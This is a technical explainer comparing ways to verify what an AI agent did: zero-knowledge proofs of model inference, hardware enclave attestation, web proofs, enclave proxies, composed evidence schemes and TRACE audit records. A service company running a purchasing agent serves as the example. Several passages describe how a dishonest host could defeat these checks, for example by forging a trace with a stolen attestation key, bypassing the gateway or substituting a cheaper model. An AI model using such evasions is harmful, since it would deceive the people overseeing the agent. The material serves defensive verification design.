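| | Flaw in constraints or verifier | Stolen attestation key |
|---|---|---|
| Who can forge | Anyone who finds the flaw and modifies a prover | Whoever holds the key |
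| Who is exposed | Everyone who accepts proofs from the affected versions | Everyone who accepts reports from that chip |
| How others learn of it | They can find and reproduce it from published code | Perhaps never |
| Remedy | One software release for all users | Revoking that chip's certificate |
| Checking an old record | The host can prove the statement again | The enclave cannot repeat the original run |

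A flaw in a zkVM can do more damage at first than a key extracted from an enclave. An attacker who knew about the RISC Zero bug needed only a modified prover, with no server, interposer or soldering iron, and could have deceived every verifier that accepted the affected versions. An attacker with a key extracted from one machine can deceive only verifiers that accept that machine, though many accept any genuine chip.

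A flawed proof system is easier to detect and repair than an enclave whose key has been stolen. Arguzz could show RISC Zero exactly which false statement its verifier accepted, and anyone with the affected version could repeat the test. The firm can then install the corrected verifier and refuse old proofs without the host's cooperation. A stolen key leaves no comparable evidence to study, and perhaps only the thief knows of the theft. Published code does not guarantee quick discovery, though, since the Zcash flaw went undiscovered for four years.

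The difference is greatest when the firm looks back at old records. Suppose the service company proved in spring that a trace stayed within the limit, and the firm learns in summer that the zkVM was faulty. The firm has the trace, so it can add up the payments itself. The insurer has only the hash and the old proof, but it can ask for a new proof of the same statement, made with the corrected zkVM. An honest host can make one if it kept the trace, but a dishonest host whose payments total 700 euros can do so only if it knows of another flaw. If the host has deleted the trace, the insurer can't tell whether the payments stayed within the limit, and is in much the same position as the holders of Zcash.

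The check is easier if the fault was in the verifier's code, as with the flaw SP1 fixed in October. The insurer could presumably run the corrected verifier on the old proof to see whether the proof's declared sizes match the data. It can skip this for Groth16 and Plonk proofs, which the SP1 flaw did not affect.

An attestation report offers neither possibility. It records a single event, in which an enclave received those offers and made that payment, and a later run can't produce new evidence of that event. If AMD or Intel revokes a chip's certificate, the firm can identify which of its reports that chip signed, but to tell forged reports from genuine ones it needs records that the host did not control, such as its own bank statement.

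## What it costs to cover an agent's model and tool calls

The proofs in the last two sections covered small computations, such as the handful of additions needed to check the purchasing agent's spending. To catch a host that swaps in a cheaper model, the evidence has to cover the model's own computation, which is far larger. Qwen2.5-32B, an openly published language model, has about 32.5 billion weights and uses nearly all of them for every token (a word or piece of a word) it processes. For 4,096 tokens, it does roughly 130 trillion multiplications.

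An enclave can do these multiplications at nearly normal speed. A zkVM would need a table row for every instruction, which is impractical at this scale, so developers write constraints directly for the model and use shortcuts that suit it.

### How a proof covers a model call

Most of a model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and a random test can check a matrix product with much less work than computing it. Suppose the host claims that A × B = C for these matrices, written row by row:

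A = (1, 2 | 3, 4), B = (5, 6 | 7, 8), C = (19, 22 | 43, 50)

The verifier picks a random column of numbers, say r = (1, 10). It computes B × r = (65, 87), then A × (65, 87) = (239, 543), and then C × r, which is also (239, 543). If C were wrong, the two results would almost certainly differ, as long as the verifier draws r from a large enough field. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this test takes 3 million multiplications instead of a billion. Proof systems for language models use a related method called sumcheck, in which the verifier needs only a few values from the prover's commitments.

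Models normally compute with fractions, while proofs need whole numbers in a finite field. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that rounds the inputs of every matrix product to 8-bit whole numbers. A weight of 0.7312 could become 94, with a note that 94 stands for 94/128. The field has about 2³¹ elements, so the developers also had to show that no sum can get large enough to wrap around. A sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit numbers is at most about 2²⁹, which fits. Without such bounds, a host could change the computation and still satisfy the equations, as with the 700-euro payment that passed as "at most 500".

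Some steps are neither additions nor multiplications, such as softmax, which uses the exponential function to turn a list of scores into probabilities. The system stores the rounded results of such functions in tables and proves these steps with lookups. A proof for 4,096 tokens needs about 108 billion lookups, which creates a problem that smaller proofs don't have. The lookup argument counts modulo p, the size of the field, so if the prover looked up the same false value exactly p times, the count would be zero. Solberg's system therefore splits the lookups into groups of at most 2³⁰, which is less than p, and checks each group's count.

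The last part is a commitment to the weights, which the host makes once. Every proof then shows that the computation used the committed weights. If the model is openly published, anyone can compute the same commitment from the public files, so a host that used the cheaper model could not make a valid proof against it.

### Measured proving times

Early systems handled only small models. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, proved a run of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters (its weights and similar numbers). Solberg reports that this took 21.8 seconds on a 16-core CPU. In 2024, zkLLM reached 13 billion parameters in about 13 minutes. Solberg compares the newest systems with zkLLM, including FlashProve, which the AI company Anthropic published in 2026.

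| System | Model | Tokens | GPU | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-13B | 2,048 | Nvidia A100 | 803 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters, 16.2 billion used per token | 24 requests of 1,024 | Nvidia H100 | 223 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | 397.5 s |
| Sable | Qwen3-32B | 4,096 | Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | 121.8 s |
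| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 3.3 billion parameters used per token | 4,096 | Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | 84.7 s |

The timings come from each system's own developers, and the systems prove different things. FlashProve hides the weights, which a company with a secret model would need. By default it checks only one token per proof, and it assumes the model always picks the most probable token. Sable's proofs cover every token of the reply and the stopping rule, but they are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg warns that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights.

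Longer texts take longer to prove because of attention, in which a model compares each token with all the earlier ones. Doubling the text roughly quadruples the comparisons. Sable took 1.57 times as long to prove one text of 16,384 tokens as to prove four texts of 4,096. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which proves steps of a model's training, reports that the softmax inside attention took 56 to 64 per cent of the proving time on models of about 1.5 billion parameters. *NanoZK* (2026) also identifies attention as the bottleneck, on much smaller models.

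Rounding also makes the model slightly worse. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 81.8 per cent on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, against 83.2 per cent for the usual 16-bit version. The firm may accept that loss, but the host has to serve the rounded model, because the proof covers only that version.

Some schemes reduce the overhead by checking only part of the computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the host commits to all the intermediate values, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals only the values along a path through the network. The verifier checks them in about 12 milliseconds. A single check could miss a change elsewhere in the network, so it gives the firm much weaker evidence than a full proof would.

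### What an enclave adds

In 2024, Russinovich and colleagues put the overhead of recent CPU enclaves below 10 per cent. Grigor and colleagues ran the same network service with and without Intel TDX. It took 152.0 seconds to complete 32 rounds of messages inside the enclave, about 12 per cent longer than the 136.1 seconds it took outside.

Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4 to 8 per cent loss of throughput on Nvidia's H100 GPU. The loss shrank when they processed more requests together or used longer inputs. They also ran Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion parameters entirely on Intel CPUs inside enclaves, and argue that this can be cheaper or more secure than using a GPU. A firm with few orders that did the same would also remove Nvidia from its trusted computing base.

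For the newer B200, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports an overhead of 1 to 3 per cent with well-configured software and 30 to 40 per cent with standard software. Part of the overhead is a fixed delay each time the processor hands work to the GPU, which matters less when the GPU handles many requests at once. The rest comes from encrypting traffic between GPUs. The measurements come from Confidential.ai, a company that works in this field, so the lower figure is probably close to the best case. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that a larger model reached its limit at fewer simultaneous requests inside the enclave than outside it, so an operator may need spare capacity.

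### Twenty model calls

Suppose an agent makes 20 model calls of 10 seconds each, one after another:

| Slowdown | Time for the 20 calls | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 seconds | No evidence |
| 1.1 times | 220 seconds | Slightly above well-configured GPU enclaves |
| 100 times | 5.6 hours | Slightly above Sable compared with a fast 8-bit server |
| 10,000 times | 23 days | The top of Grigor and colleagues' 2025 estimate for cryptographic proofs |

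Sable took 41 to 50 times as long to prove Qwen2.5-32B's answers as its own software took to compute them, and about 90 times as long as widely used software took with an 8-bit version of the model. At these rates, proving the 20 calls would take between 2.3 and 5 hours.

These factors are too high for many agents, because Solberg measured calls with a long prompt and only 16 new tokens. A model reads its prompt quickly but writes its reply one token at a time, whereas proving time depends almost entirely on the total number of tokens. On Sable's software, a call with 4,096 tokens in total, about 230 of them in the reply, would take roughly 10 seconds. Its proof would take about 92.5 seconds, or nine times as long. Proving 20 such calls would take one GPU 31 minutes, or 21 minutes in groups of four. On a busy server that answers many requests together, each call uses less GPU time, so the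 factor would be higher.

Solberg prices a proof of this size at 6.4 US cents. The purchasing agent makes two model calls per order, so if it used an open model of this size, proving both calls would take three minutes and cost about 13 cents, which the firm could easily afford on a 420-euro order.

The firm would then have to store and check the proofs, which can be far larger than an attestation report. The 2024 figures below are from Russinovich and colleagues:

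| Evidence | Size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP report, compressed (2024) | About 640 bytes | 13 ms |
| Intel SGX report, compressed (2024) | About 2,355 bytes | 27 ms |
| Simplest zero-knowledge proofs (2024) | 64 bytes | Under 1 ms |
| Nova, a system for large circuits (2024) | About 9 KB | 100 ms |
| zkLLM, Llama-2-7B | 183 KB | 2.36 s |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s |

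Sable's proofs are large partly because Sable relies only on hash functions. Solberg has built only part of the software for compressing them with a second proof.

### When the model sits behind a company's API

Many agents send text over the internet to an AI company's API, and the company runs the model on its own machines. To cover that computation, the company would have to run the model in an enclave and share the enclave's reports, or generate the zero-knowledge proofs itself.

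A model company has reasons not to provide this evidence. Its weights and the instructions it adds to customers' prompts are secret. Some companies also run models on chips other than Nvidia's, such as Google's TPUs, which GPU enclaves don't cover. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proof of a rounded model also doesn't describe the model a company really runs, which computes with fractions.

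Song proposes that the company commit to its real model and serve it as usual. After each reply, the company proves a random sample of the steps and shows that each result is within the normal range of rounding error. If at least half of the computation is wrong, each sampled step has at least a one in two chance of exposing it, so the chance that 105 samples all miss it is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. But with these default settings, a company could skip just under half of the work on every reply and still pass. Lowering the threshold to a tenth takes 691 samples for each kind of check instead of 105, and about 6.6 times as much proving work. The prototype needed 450 seconds of GPU time to prove a reply from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, at a weaker security setting. The proposal is a preprint by one independent researcher, and an AI company would still have to adopt it.

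Without the company's help, the firm can still get evidence of what passed between the agent and the API.

### Web proofs

A recording of a TLS connection does not prove what the server sent. Both ends hold the same keys after the handshake, so the host could write a false reply, encrypt it and claim it came from the server.

A web proof prevents this by adding a third party, the notary, which holds part of the client's side of the connection. For a model call, it works like this:

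1. The host and the notary open a TLS connection to the AI company together. Neither can complete it alone.
2. They jointly encrypt the host's request. The notary never sees the prompt or the API key, the password that identifies the customer.
3. The server replies as it would to any client, and only the host can read the reply.
4. The notary signs a commitment to the whole exchange.
5. The host gives the firm the signature and the parts of the exchange that the firm needs, leaving out the API key.
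6. The firm checks the notary's signature and the server's identity, then checks that the request and reply match the trace.

The firm has to trust the notary and the server. Grigor and colleagues call this weaker than the trust that an enclave requires. That is fair for privacy, since the notary never sees the text, but less so for the truth of the record, since a notary that helps the host can sign an invented exchange, just as a thief with an attestation key can sign an invented report. The firm should therefore choose the notary, or at least make sure the service company doesn't run it. Grigor and colleagues suggest splitting the notary's role among several organisations or running it in an enclave. The 12 per cent overhead for TDX given earlier comes from their test of a notary.

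The firm also learns nothing about how the server produced its reply. If the host uses one of the resellers that pass off cheap models as GPT-5, a web proof will correctly show that the reseller sent the reply, but not which model wrote it.

### Enclave proxies

An enclave proxy is a small program in an enclave that makes the call on the agent's behalf. It is useful when the agent itself runs outside an enclave:

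1. The host sends its request to the proxy, including any password the server requires.
2. The proxy opens its own TLS connection to the server and checks the server's certificate.
3. It forwards the request and receives the reply.
4. It signs a record of both, with an attestation report to show which program did so.
5. The firm checks the report and the record, and compares them with the trace.

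The proxy needs no notary, but the firm has to trust the chip maker and the enclave as well as the server. The proxy also handles passwords and prompts in readable form, so an attacker needs only a side channel that reads memory to steal them. If the service company owns the proxy's machine, it could use an interposer to extract the attestation key and forge records. The firm therefore has the same reason as with a notary to want someone independent to run the machine.

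Grigor and colleagues timed both methods with a request of 500 bytes and a reply of 1 kilobyte. Times are in seconds per message:

| Model | Direct call | Enclave proxy | Web proof, first message | Web proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |

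Producing a web proof takes more work as more text passes through the connection, regardless of the model's size. An agent usually resends the whole conversation with every call, so the work grows during a run. Grigor and colleagues report a typical overhead of under 3 times, but by the 32nd message it ranged from 1.9 to 7.9 times and was highest for the fastest models. They suggest having the agent summarise older messages to keep the text short.

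In the example of 20 ten-second calls, a web proof would add about 40 seconds if the delay grows evenly and the messages are as short as in the test. Real agents often send much longer messages. The public notary in the test accepted only 4 kilobytes of requests per session (roughly 1,000 tokens), and the researchers' own notary accepted 64 kilobytes.

An agent can use both methods. Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent that fetched public market prices through an enclave proxy and used web proofs for its language model calls. A trading decision took 5.8 seconds, compared with 4.2 seconds when the model call also went through the proxy. The purchasing agent could use a proxy for the price search, which involves little private information, and web proofs for the model calls.

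### Why two honest runs can differ

The firm can't reliably check a model call by repeating it, because a second run can give a different answer even if nobody tampered with either one. The model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software around it usually uses those probabilities to pick one at random.

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 50 per cent to supplier A, 30 per cent to B and 20 per cent to C. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks A if the number is below 0.5, B if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and C otherwise. A draw of 0.62 in one run gives B, and a draw of 0.31 in another gives A.

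A model's results can vary even with the randomness turned off. Computers round fractions after every operation, so the order of additions can affect the result. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Solberg notes that a model's results change with the software, the number of requests processed together and the order of additions. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. Because the model reads its own earlier tokens, the rest of the answer may change too.

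One response is to accept approximate matches. *TOPLOC* describes a method in which the host sends a fingerprint of the model's intermediate values, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The verifier runs the same text through the model and checks that its own values are close enough. In the developers' tests, the method caught every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms, even across different GPUs. The verifier needs the model's weights, so, as Song points out, customers can use the method with open models but not with models whose weights are secret.

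An enclave avoids the problem because its report covers the run that happened, without anyone repeating it. A zero-knowledge proof needs an exact function. If the host serves the ordinary model and tries to prove the rounded one, the two will often choose different tokens, and even an honest host will then have no valid proof of its answer. In Solberg's test, the two models agreed on 86.3 per cent of tokens. If disagreements were independent, they would agree on every token of a 20-token answer only about 5 per cent of the time.

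Sable's whole-number model always gives the same result for the same input. It derives even its random choices from a number the client sends. If the firm supplies that number, the host that ran the agent ten times and kept the run it liked would get the same answer every time, as long as the inputs stayed the same. The host could still rerun the price search until the offers changed, so the firm would want proof of when that search took place.

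With an API, the firm has no such control, and web proofs don't stop the host from running the agent ten times and keeping only one run. But if the firm holds the account with the AI company, the account's usage record will show 20 model calls for an order that needed two.

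## When a proof is computed over an enclave's record

An enclave can record an agent's whole run at close to normal speed, while generating a zero-knowledge proof of the same run can take hours. Several designs therefore run the agent in an enclave that records its actions, and use the proof only for a short statement about that record, for example that the agent's payments stay within a limit.

*INTCC* (2026), a framework for programs that keep interacting with users and tools while they run in an enclave, works this way. Attested software called the runtime writes an entry for each operation, so a run becomes a list τ = (e₁, …, eₙ). The runtime commits to the list and makes a zero-knowledge proof of this statement:

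there is a τ that matches the commitment C, and τ satisfies the policy

The policy in *INTCC* governs where data may flow. The data's owner checks the attestation of C and then the proof, without seeing the entries. Anyone with a copy of the trace can hash it and compare the result with C, which would expose a cloud company that dropped or replaced an entry.

The insurer's proof in the purchasing example fits the same arrangement if the hash of the trace comes from an attestation report.

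*INTCC* does not prove the individual steps of the run. It calls such proofs unnecessary under its threat model, because attestation already establishes that the genuine runtime wrote the trace and recorded what happened. That reasoning holds only if the enclave has not been compromised.

### A valid proof about a false trace

The insurer's checks show that a trace exists, that someone with an accepted key signed its hash, and that the payments in it total no more than 500 euros. To conclude that the agent obeyed the limit, the insurer must also rely on the five premises behind every attestation report, the first of which is that the attestation key is secret.

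Suppose that the service company has extracted such a key from a second-hand Intel server with an interposer. It then does the following:

1. It pays 700 euros to its favoured supplier from its own pooled account.
2. It writes a trace in which the agent pays 420 euros, and includes the firm's random number and the order number.
3. It hashes this trace and signs a report that contains the hash and the approved agent's published measurement.
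4. It makes a zero-knowledge proof that a trace with this hash has payments of at most 500 euros.

The last step requires no cheating, because 420 is less than 500. The insurer's software accepts both the report and the proof.

| Statement | True? |
|---|---|
| A trace with this hash exists, and its payments total at most 500 euros | Yes |
| Someone with an accepted attestation key signed this hash | Yes |
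| The approved program wrote this trace inside an enclave | No |
| The agent paid at most 500 euros | No |

The zero-knowledge proof covers only the first row. A longer proof or a formally verified zkVM would make the insurer more certain of that row, but not of the others. A leaked key is the simplest way to produce this result, but a host that replaces the agent program after launch, as StackWarp allows, would also produce it.

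Hiding the trace also makes the fraud harder to notice. The firm has the full trace and might compare it with a delivery note or a supplier's invoice. The insurer can't make that comparison because it has only a hash. It could partly make up for this by requiring the proof to reveal the total and the payment's reference number, then checking both with the bank.

The enclave could have checked the limit itself and signed the result, and the insurer would have relied on the same five premises. The zero-knowledge proof therefore adds almost no protection against a dishonest host, but this method lets the host answer questions that nobody had thought of when the agent ran. If the insurer asks a year later whether any payment went to a particular country, the enclave cannot repeat the run, but the host can prove the answer from the stored trace and the old report.

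*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) measures a system for proving that data passed between agents obeys a policy. The proofs assume that the value an agent commits to is true, and the paper calls the lack of evidence for this the source-integrity gap. It contrasts this approach with *Proof of Execution* (2026), which uses signed records instead of zero-knowledge proofs and assumes that the component writing them is trustworthy. Neither assumption is safe when the service company controls the machine and profits from a false figure.

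### Proving that a report is valid

A zero-knowledge proof can also show that the attestation report was checked. *TrustMee* (2026) packages the verifier's usual checks as portable programs. It makes no zero-knowledge proofs, but a host could presumably run similar checks in a zkVM. The quote and its certificates would be the private witness. The public part would contain Intel's root certificate, the expected measurement, and hashes of the trace and of the revocation data.

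Proving that a single report is valid achieves little. The benefit comes with many reports. A thousand compressed AMD reports take up about 640 kilobytes and 13 seconds to check, while one proof that all thousand are valid could be a few hundred bytes long and take milliseconds to check. The savings matter most on a blockchain, where many computers repeat every check.

The verifier now has to trust the proof system as well as the chip maker, so either a stolen key or a missing constraint is enough to deceive it. Revocation is also harder to handle. If the host makes the proof on 1 June and Intel revokes the key on 10 July, the proof still correctly shows that the key was not on the June revocation list. The verifier needs to see which list the host used and demand a new proof against the current one. An honest host can provide this if it kept its reports.

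A host may also want the proof to hide which chip signed each report, for instance to conceal how many servers it has. If a chip is later revoked, the verifier could not tell which of the thousand reports came from the revoked chip and would have to ask for all of them again. The proof can still show that every chip is on a list of machines in guarded data centres without revealing which ones.

### VET and its composition theorem

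VET, a framework that Grigor and colleagues propose, is for agents whose steps have different kinds of evidence. It centers on the Agent Identity Document, which lists the agent's model and tools and specifies how to verify the output of each. Their sample document, for a trading agent, names a version of GPT-4o, the address of OpenAI's API, and the public key of the notary whose web proofs the verifier should accept. It also contains hashes of the code that builds each request and reads each reply. For the price feed, it names a committee of seven members that must agree on the price. The hash of the whole document is the agent's identifier, so changing the model or notary changes the identifier.

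The verifier uses the document to determine which checks to make. It checks the proof for each component, then checks that each tool received the model's request and that the model's next input contained the tool's result. Otherwise a host could combine a genuine price search from one order with a genuine model call from another. The firm also has to read the document before accepting it, because a service company that writes its own document could name a notary that it runs.

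For the purchasing agent, the document might specify this evidence:

| Step | Evidence | Who could forge it |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | Web proofs | Anyone with the notary's signing key |
| Price search | Enclave proxy | Anyone with an accepted attestation key |
| Spending check | Zero-knowledge proof | Anyone who finds a flaw in the proof system |
| Payment | Receipt signed by the bank | Anyone with the bank's signing key |

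Grigor and colleagues prove a theorem about such combinations. Write Adv(c) for the set of attackers that the evidence for component c resists. The whole scheme then resists

Adv(agent) = Adv(model) ∩ Adv(tool 1) ∩ … ∩ Adv(tool n)

which is the set of attackers that every component resists. The proof is by contradiction. If the verifier accepts an output that the agent never produced, although all the steps fit together, at least one component proof must be a forgery, and the attacker has broken that component.

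The theorem guarantees nothing about the agent as a whole against a service company with a stolen attestation key, because the enclave proxy does not resist such a company. The actual damage depends on which steps the company can forge. Here it can invent a price list in which the 350-euro offer costs 465 euros, so the model will choose from false offers, but it cannot forge the spending check or the bank's receipt. A firm that worries most about overspending should therefore keep those two steps independent of any enclave.

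The theorem also has to allow for luck over a long run. Suppose the agent produces 10,000 component proofs, each of which an attacker could forge with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their chances, so the chance of any forgery is at most

10,000 × 2⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2¹³·³ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2⁻⁸⁷

or about 8 in 10²⁷. If one of the 10,000 is an attestation report and the host has a key that signs it, that term becomes 1 and the small number no longer means anything. Even a modest risk of a leak swamps it. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the host has the key, the total risk is also about 1 in 1,000, and stronger proofs for the other 9,999 steps won't reduce it. An agent that depends on 100 servers with different keys, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a leak, has a 9.5 per cent chance that at least one has leaked.

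The theorem applies to an agent with one language model that calls its tools in sequence. Grigor and colleagues leave agents that work in parallel or supervise each other to future work. Their scheme also does not protect against the reuse of old proofs. To fix this, they suggest timestamps or a randomness beacon, a public service that publishes new random numbers at regular intervals.

### Binding an audit to the code that runs

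The reverse of the insurer's problem arises when someone has examined the code but nobody knows whether it is running. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) observe in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of how blockchain technology and AI can support each other, that some organisations claim to run one program but run, or are suspected of running, another. For example, an auditor could prove mathematically that the purchasing program never lets an order exceed 500 euros, and the service company could display the certificate while running a different program.

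An attestation report identifies the program by a 48-byte hash, from which a reader can't tell what the program does. Whether a program reflects what its user wanted is a separate question for Allen and colleagues.

A shared hash connects the two pieces of evidence. Let H be the measurement of the agent's virtual machine:

1. The auditor signs the statement "a machine with measurement H refuses any payment that takes an order above 500 euros".
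2. The attestation report shows that a machine with measurement H produced this trace.
3. Therefore a machine that refuses such payments produced this trace.

The firm no longer needs to read the code, but it has to trust the auditor and the auditor's tools. The conclusion doesn't follow if H means different things in the two statements. Auditors usually read source code, so the auditor also has to rebuild the whole measured image reproducibly and sign the resulting measurement. If the limit is in a file that the host supplies after launch, the auditor has to disclose this, and the firm needs separate evidence of the file's contents.

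Audits can also turn out to be wrong. If the auditor later finds that the program ignores payments in other currencies, every report with measurement H is still valid and every copy of the audit still has a valid signature. The firm therefore has to check a list of withdrawn audits, just as it checks for revoked chip certificates.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) builds a similar link into a system that approves individual actions. When an action depends on a calculation, such as a drug dose, the agent runs approved, audited code and submits an enclave report or a zero-knowledge proof. A central hub checks this evidence against the code's registered hash and uses only the verified result when it applies its policy. The hub can then issue a signed receipt, which the policy for a later action may require.

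Some companies won't let customers see their agent's code. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) makes only part of the system public. This part is an open-source wrapper containing the guardrail, a program that checks the agent's inputs and outputs. The hardware measures the wrapper, which then loads the company's private agent as a secret input. For each request x and response r, the attestation report contains Hash(x, r), so the user can verify that the response passed through this guardrail.

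With the spending check as the guardrail, the service company could keep its prompts secret and the firm would have to audit only the wrapper. The firm would still not know which agent was inside the wrapper, or whether that agent favoured one supplier. *Attestable Audit* (2026) addresses the related need to attest properties of proprietary software without disclosing the software.

### What a TRACE record contains

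TRACE, the specification mentioned earlier in connection with the Hugging Face attack, puts many of these pieces in one signed file. OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). It relies on existing standards, including the attestation roles that Birkholz and colleagues describe. The example record in AgenTrust's *TRACE*, the project's own page from June 2026, has these main parts:

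| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Agent | An identifier for the agent, and the time of issue |
| Model | Provider, name, version and a hash of the weights |
| Runtime | The type of enclave and its measurement |
| Policy | A hash of the rules, and whether the software enforced them |
| Tool transcript | A hash of the record of tool calls, and their number |
| Build | Which system compiled the software |
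| Appraisal | An outside verifier's verdict on the evidence |
| Transparency | The record's address in a public log that can only grow |
| Key | The public key for checking the record's signature |

AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* documents the project's reference implementation. It is a gateway for tool calls that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. When the gateway starts, it hashes its own code, rules and settings and has the hardware sign a report that contains that hash in its message field. It checks each tool call against the rules, then allows it, blocks it or removes part of it. It adds each decision to a chain in which every entry includes the hash of the one before. At the end of the session, it signs the record with a secret key that, by design, never leaves the enclave.

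The firm would use such a record to check that the gateway applied the approved rules, including one against payments above 500 euros. If the service company deleted a payment from the chain, the later hashes would no longer match. The firm has to read the policy field carefully, because in "advisory" mode the gateway logs a forbidden call and lets it proceed, so a genuine record can accompany a payment of 700 euros. In software mode, which needs no special hardware, the gateway still signs its records but has no hardware report to support them.

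*Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) describes further limits. Siddique is the chief platform officer at OPAQUE, the specification's main promoter, so these are concessions. The evidence shows which rules the enclave loaded, but not whether they were the right ones. It covers the gateway, but not yet the server at the other end of the tool call. It also assumes the attacker has no physical access to the machine. The gateway produces one record per session unless the operator chooses one per call.

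The evidence covers only what passes through the gateway, so a service company that has the password for the payment service can make a payment that bypasses the gateway. It can also send the gateway a request that no model made. The record would then correctly show, for example, an allowed payment of 420 euros to an approved supplier, even though an employee chose the supplier.

The model field needs similar caution. The example record names a Claude model from Anthropic and gives a hash of its weights. If the agent reaches the model through Anthropic's API, the agent's enclave has no weights to hash and can only copy a hash from somewhere else.

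The gateway's hash of its own code doesn't by itself prove which code is running. The hardware signs whatever the program puts in the message field, so a modified gateway could supply the approved hash. The firm therefore also has to compare the launch measurement, which the hardware computes, with a value that covers the gateway software.

The signing arrangement also makes theft easier. The chip signs the report, but the gateway's own key signs the record, so a thief with that key can forge records without the attestation key. Chuang and colleagues used TEE.fail to extract keys of that kind from AMD machines. By default, the gateway treats its hardware report as fresh for 24 hours, so a thief has up to a day to use the key before a careful verifier expects a new report.

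The arrangements around the specification are still unsettled. In August the Linux Foundation said that the Coalition for Secure AI would host the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine later learned that the foundation and OPAQUE had removed every mention of the coalition from their statements. The Linux Foundation counts nearly 135,000 downloads of the TRACE software in ten weeks, but downloads do not show how many organisations use it. Siddique proposes letting anyone produce the evidence for free while commercial authorities vouch for it, and admits that this could bring back the concentration an open format is meant to avoid.

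### Two vendors' enclaves at once

Adding a second enclave from another manufacturer doesn't necessarily protect a trace if one enclave's key leaks. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for identifying agents, describes CrossGuard, a system in which Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP enclaves verify each other's attestation. This lets them work together across cloud companies, but it doesn't make the result harder to forge. If the Intel enclave calls the model and the AMD enclave makes the payment, an attacker who breaks either one can falsify part of the trace, as in VET's theorem.

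A second enclave helps only if both enclaves attest to the same fact and the firm rejects the evidence unless the attestations agree. An attacker then has to break both, so the pair resists any attacker that at least one of them resists. In VET's notation, the set of attackers the pair resists becomes the union of the two enclaves' sets instead of their intersection.

Both enclaves also need to observe the fact independently. The AMD enclave should open its own connection to the bank and read what the agent paid, because if it only signs the Intel enclave's finished trace, a false trace will get two signatures.

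How much this helps depends on the attack. Mior works only on AMD processors, so in November 2026, while AMD's customers were waiting for a full fix, the Intel enclave could still have contradicted a false AMD report. If a host has a 2 per cent chance of being able to break each product, and the chances are independent, it has a 0.04 per cent chance of being able to break both.

The risks to the two enclaves are not independent if the service company owns both servers. TEE.fail and DDRop both work on Intel and AMD machines. A host that has learned to use an interposer on the first server can use it on the second, and the combined risk may then be close to the 2 per cent for a single enclave. Buying from two vendors therefore protects the firm mainly against flaws in one vendor's product.

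### Several independent hosts

Using hosts with different owners addresses that weakness. Suppose three companies each run the price search in an enclave, and the firm accepts a price list only if two of them agree. If each company has an independent 5 per cent chance of cheating, the chance that at least two cheat is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7 per cent

and the two cheats would also have to tell the same lie. Larger groups tolerate more. The committee of seven in VET's sample document uses a protocol that still works if two members are dishonest.

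Grigor and colleagues note that this approach requires every host to get the same result, which makes it awkward for prices that change from second to second. It also takes a lot of computation for large models. The hosts can't usefully repeat model calls and payments, so one host could act while the others check a web proof of the model's answer and read the bank's record of the payment.

The firm also has to find three companies that are independent of one another. Companies that rent machines from the same cloud provider all depend on that provider's staff and hypervisor. A firm buying toner may decide that hiring three operators would cost more than the fraud it would prevent.

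### Proofs for the decisive steps

A remedy that needs less computation is to find the few steps on which the firm's money depends and produce evidence for them that does not rely on the enclave. For the purchasing agent, these steps are the checks against the spending limit and the list of approved suppliers. The program that performs them is tiny compared with a language model, so a zero-knowledge proof of its execution is practical.

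The proof then has to start from data that the host could not have written. Suppose the bank signs its monthly statement. The service company proves that it has a statement with a valid signature from this bank, that the payments for each order total at most 500 euros, and that every recipient is on the approved list. The insurer sees the bank's public key, the account, the month and the result. If the payment was 700 euros, the host can't use a stolen attestation key to prove that it was within the limit, because that would take the bank's key or a flaw in the proof system.

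Most banks don't sign statements in a form a program can check, so the host may need a web proof of the bank's page. The insurer then relies on the notary as well. The proof should cover the whole statement rather than single receipts, or the host could prove that the 420-euro payment was within the limit and leave out the 200 euros that followed. If the host pays from a pooled account, the statement must also link each payment to an order, or the host could assign the extra 200 euros to another customer.

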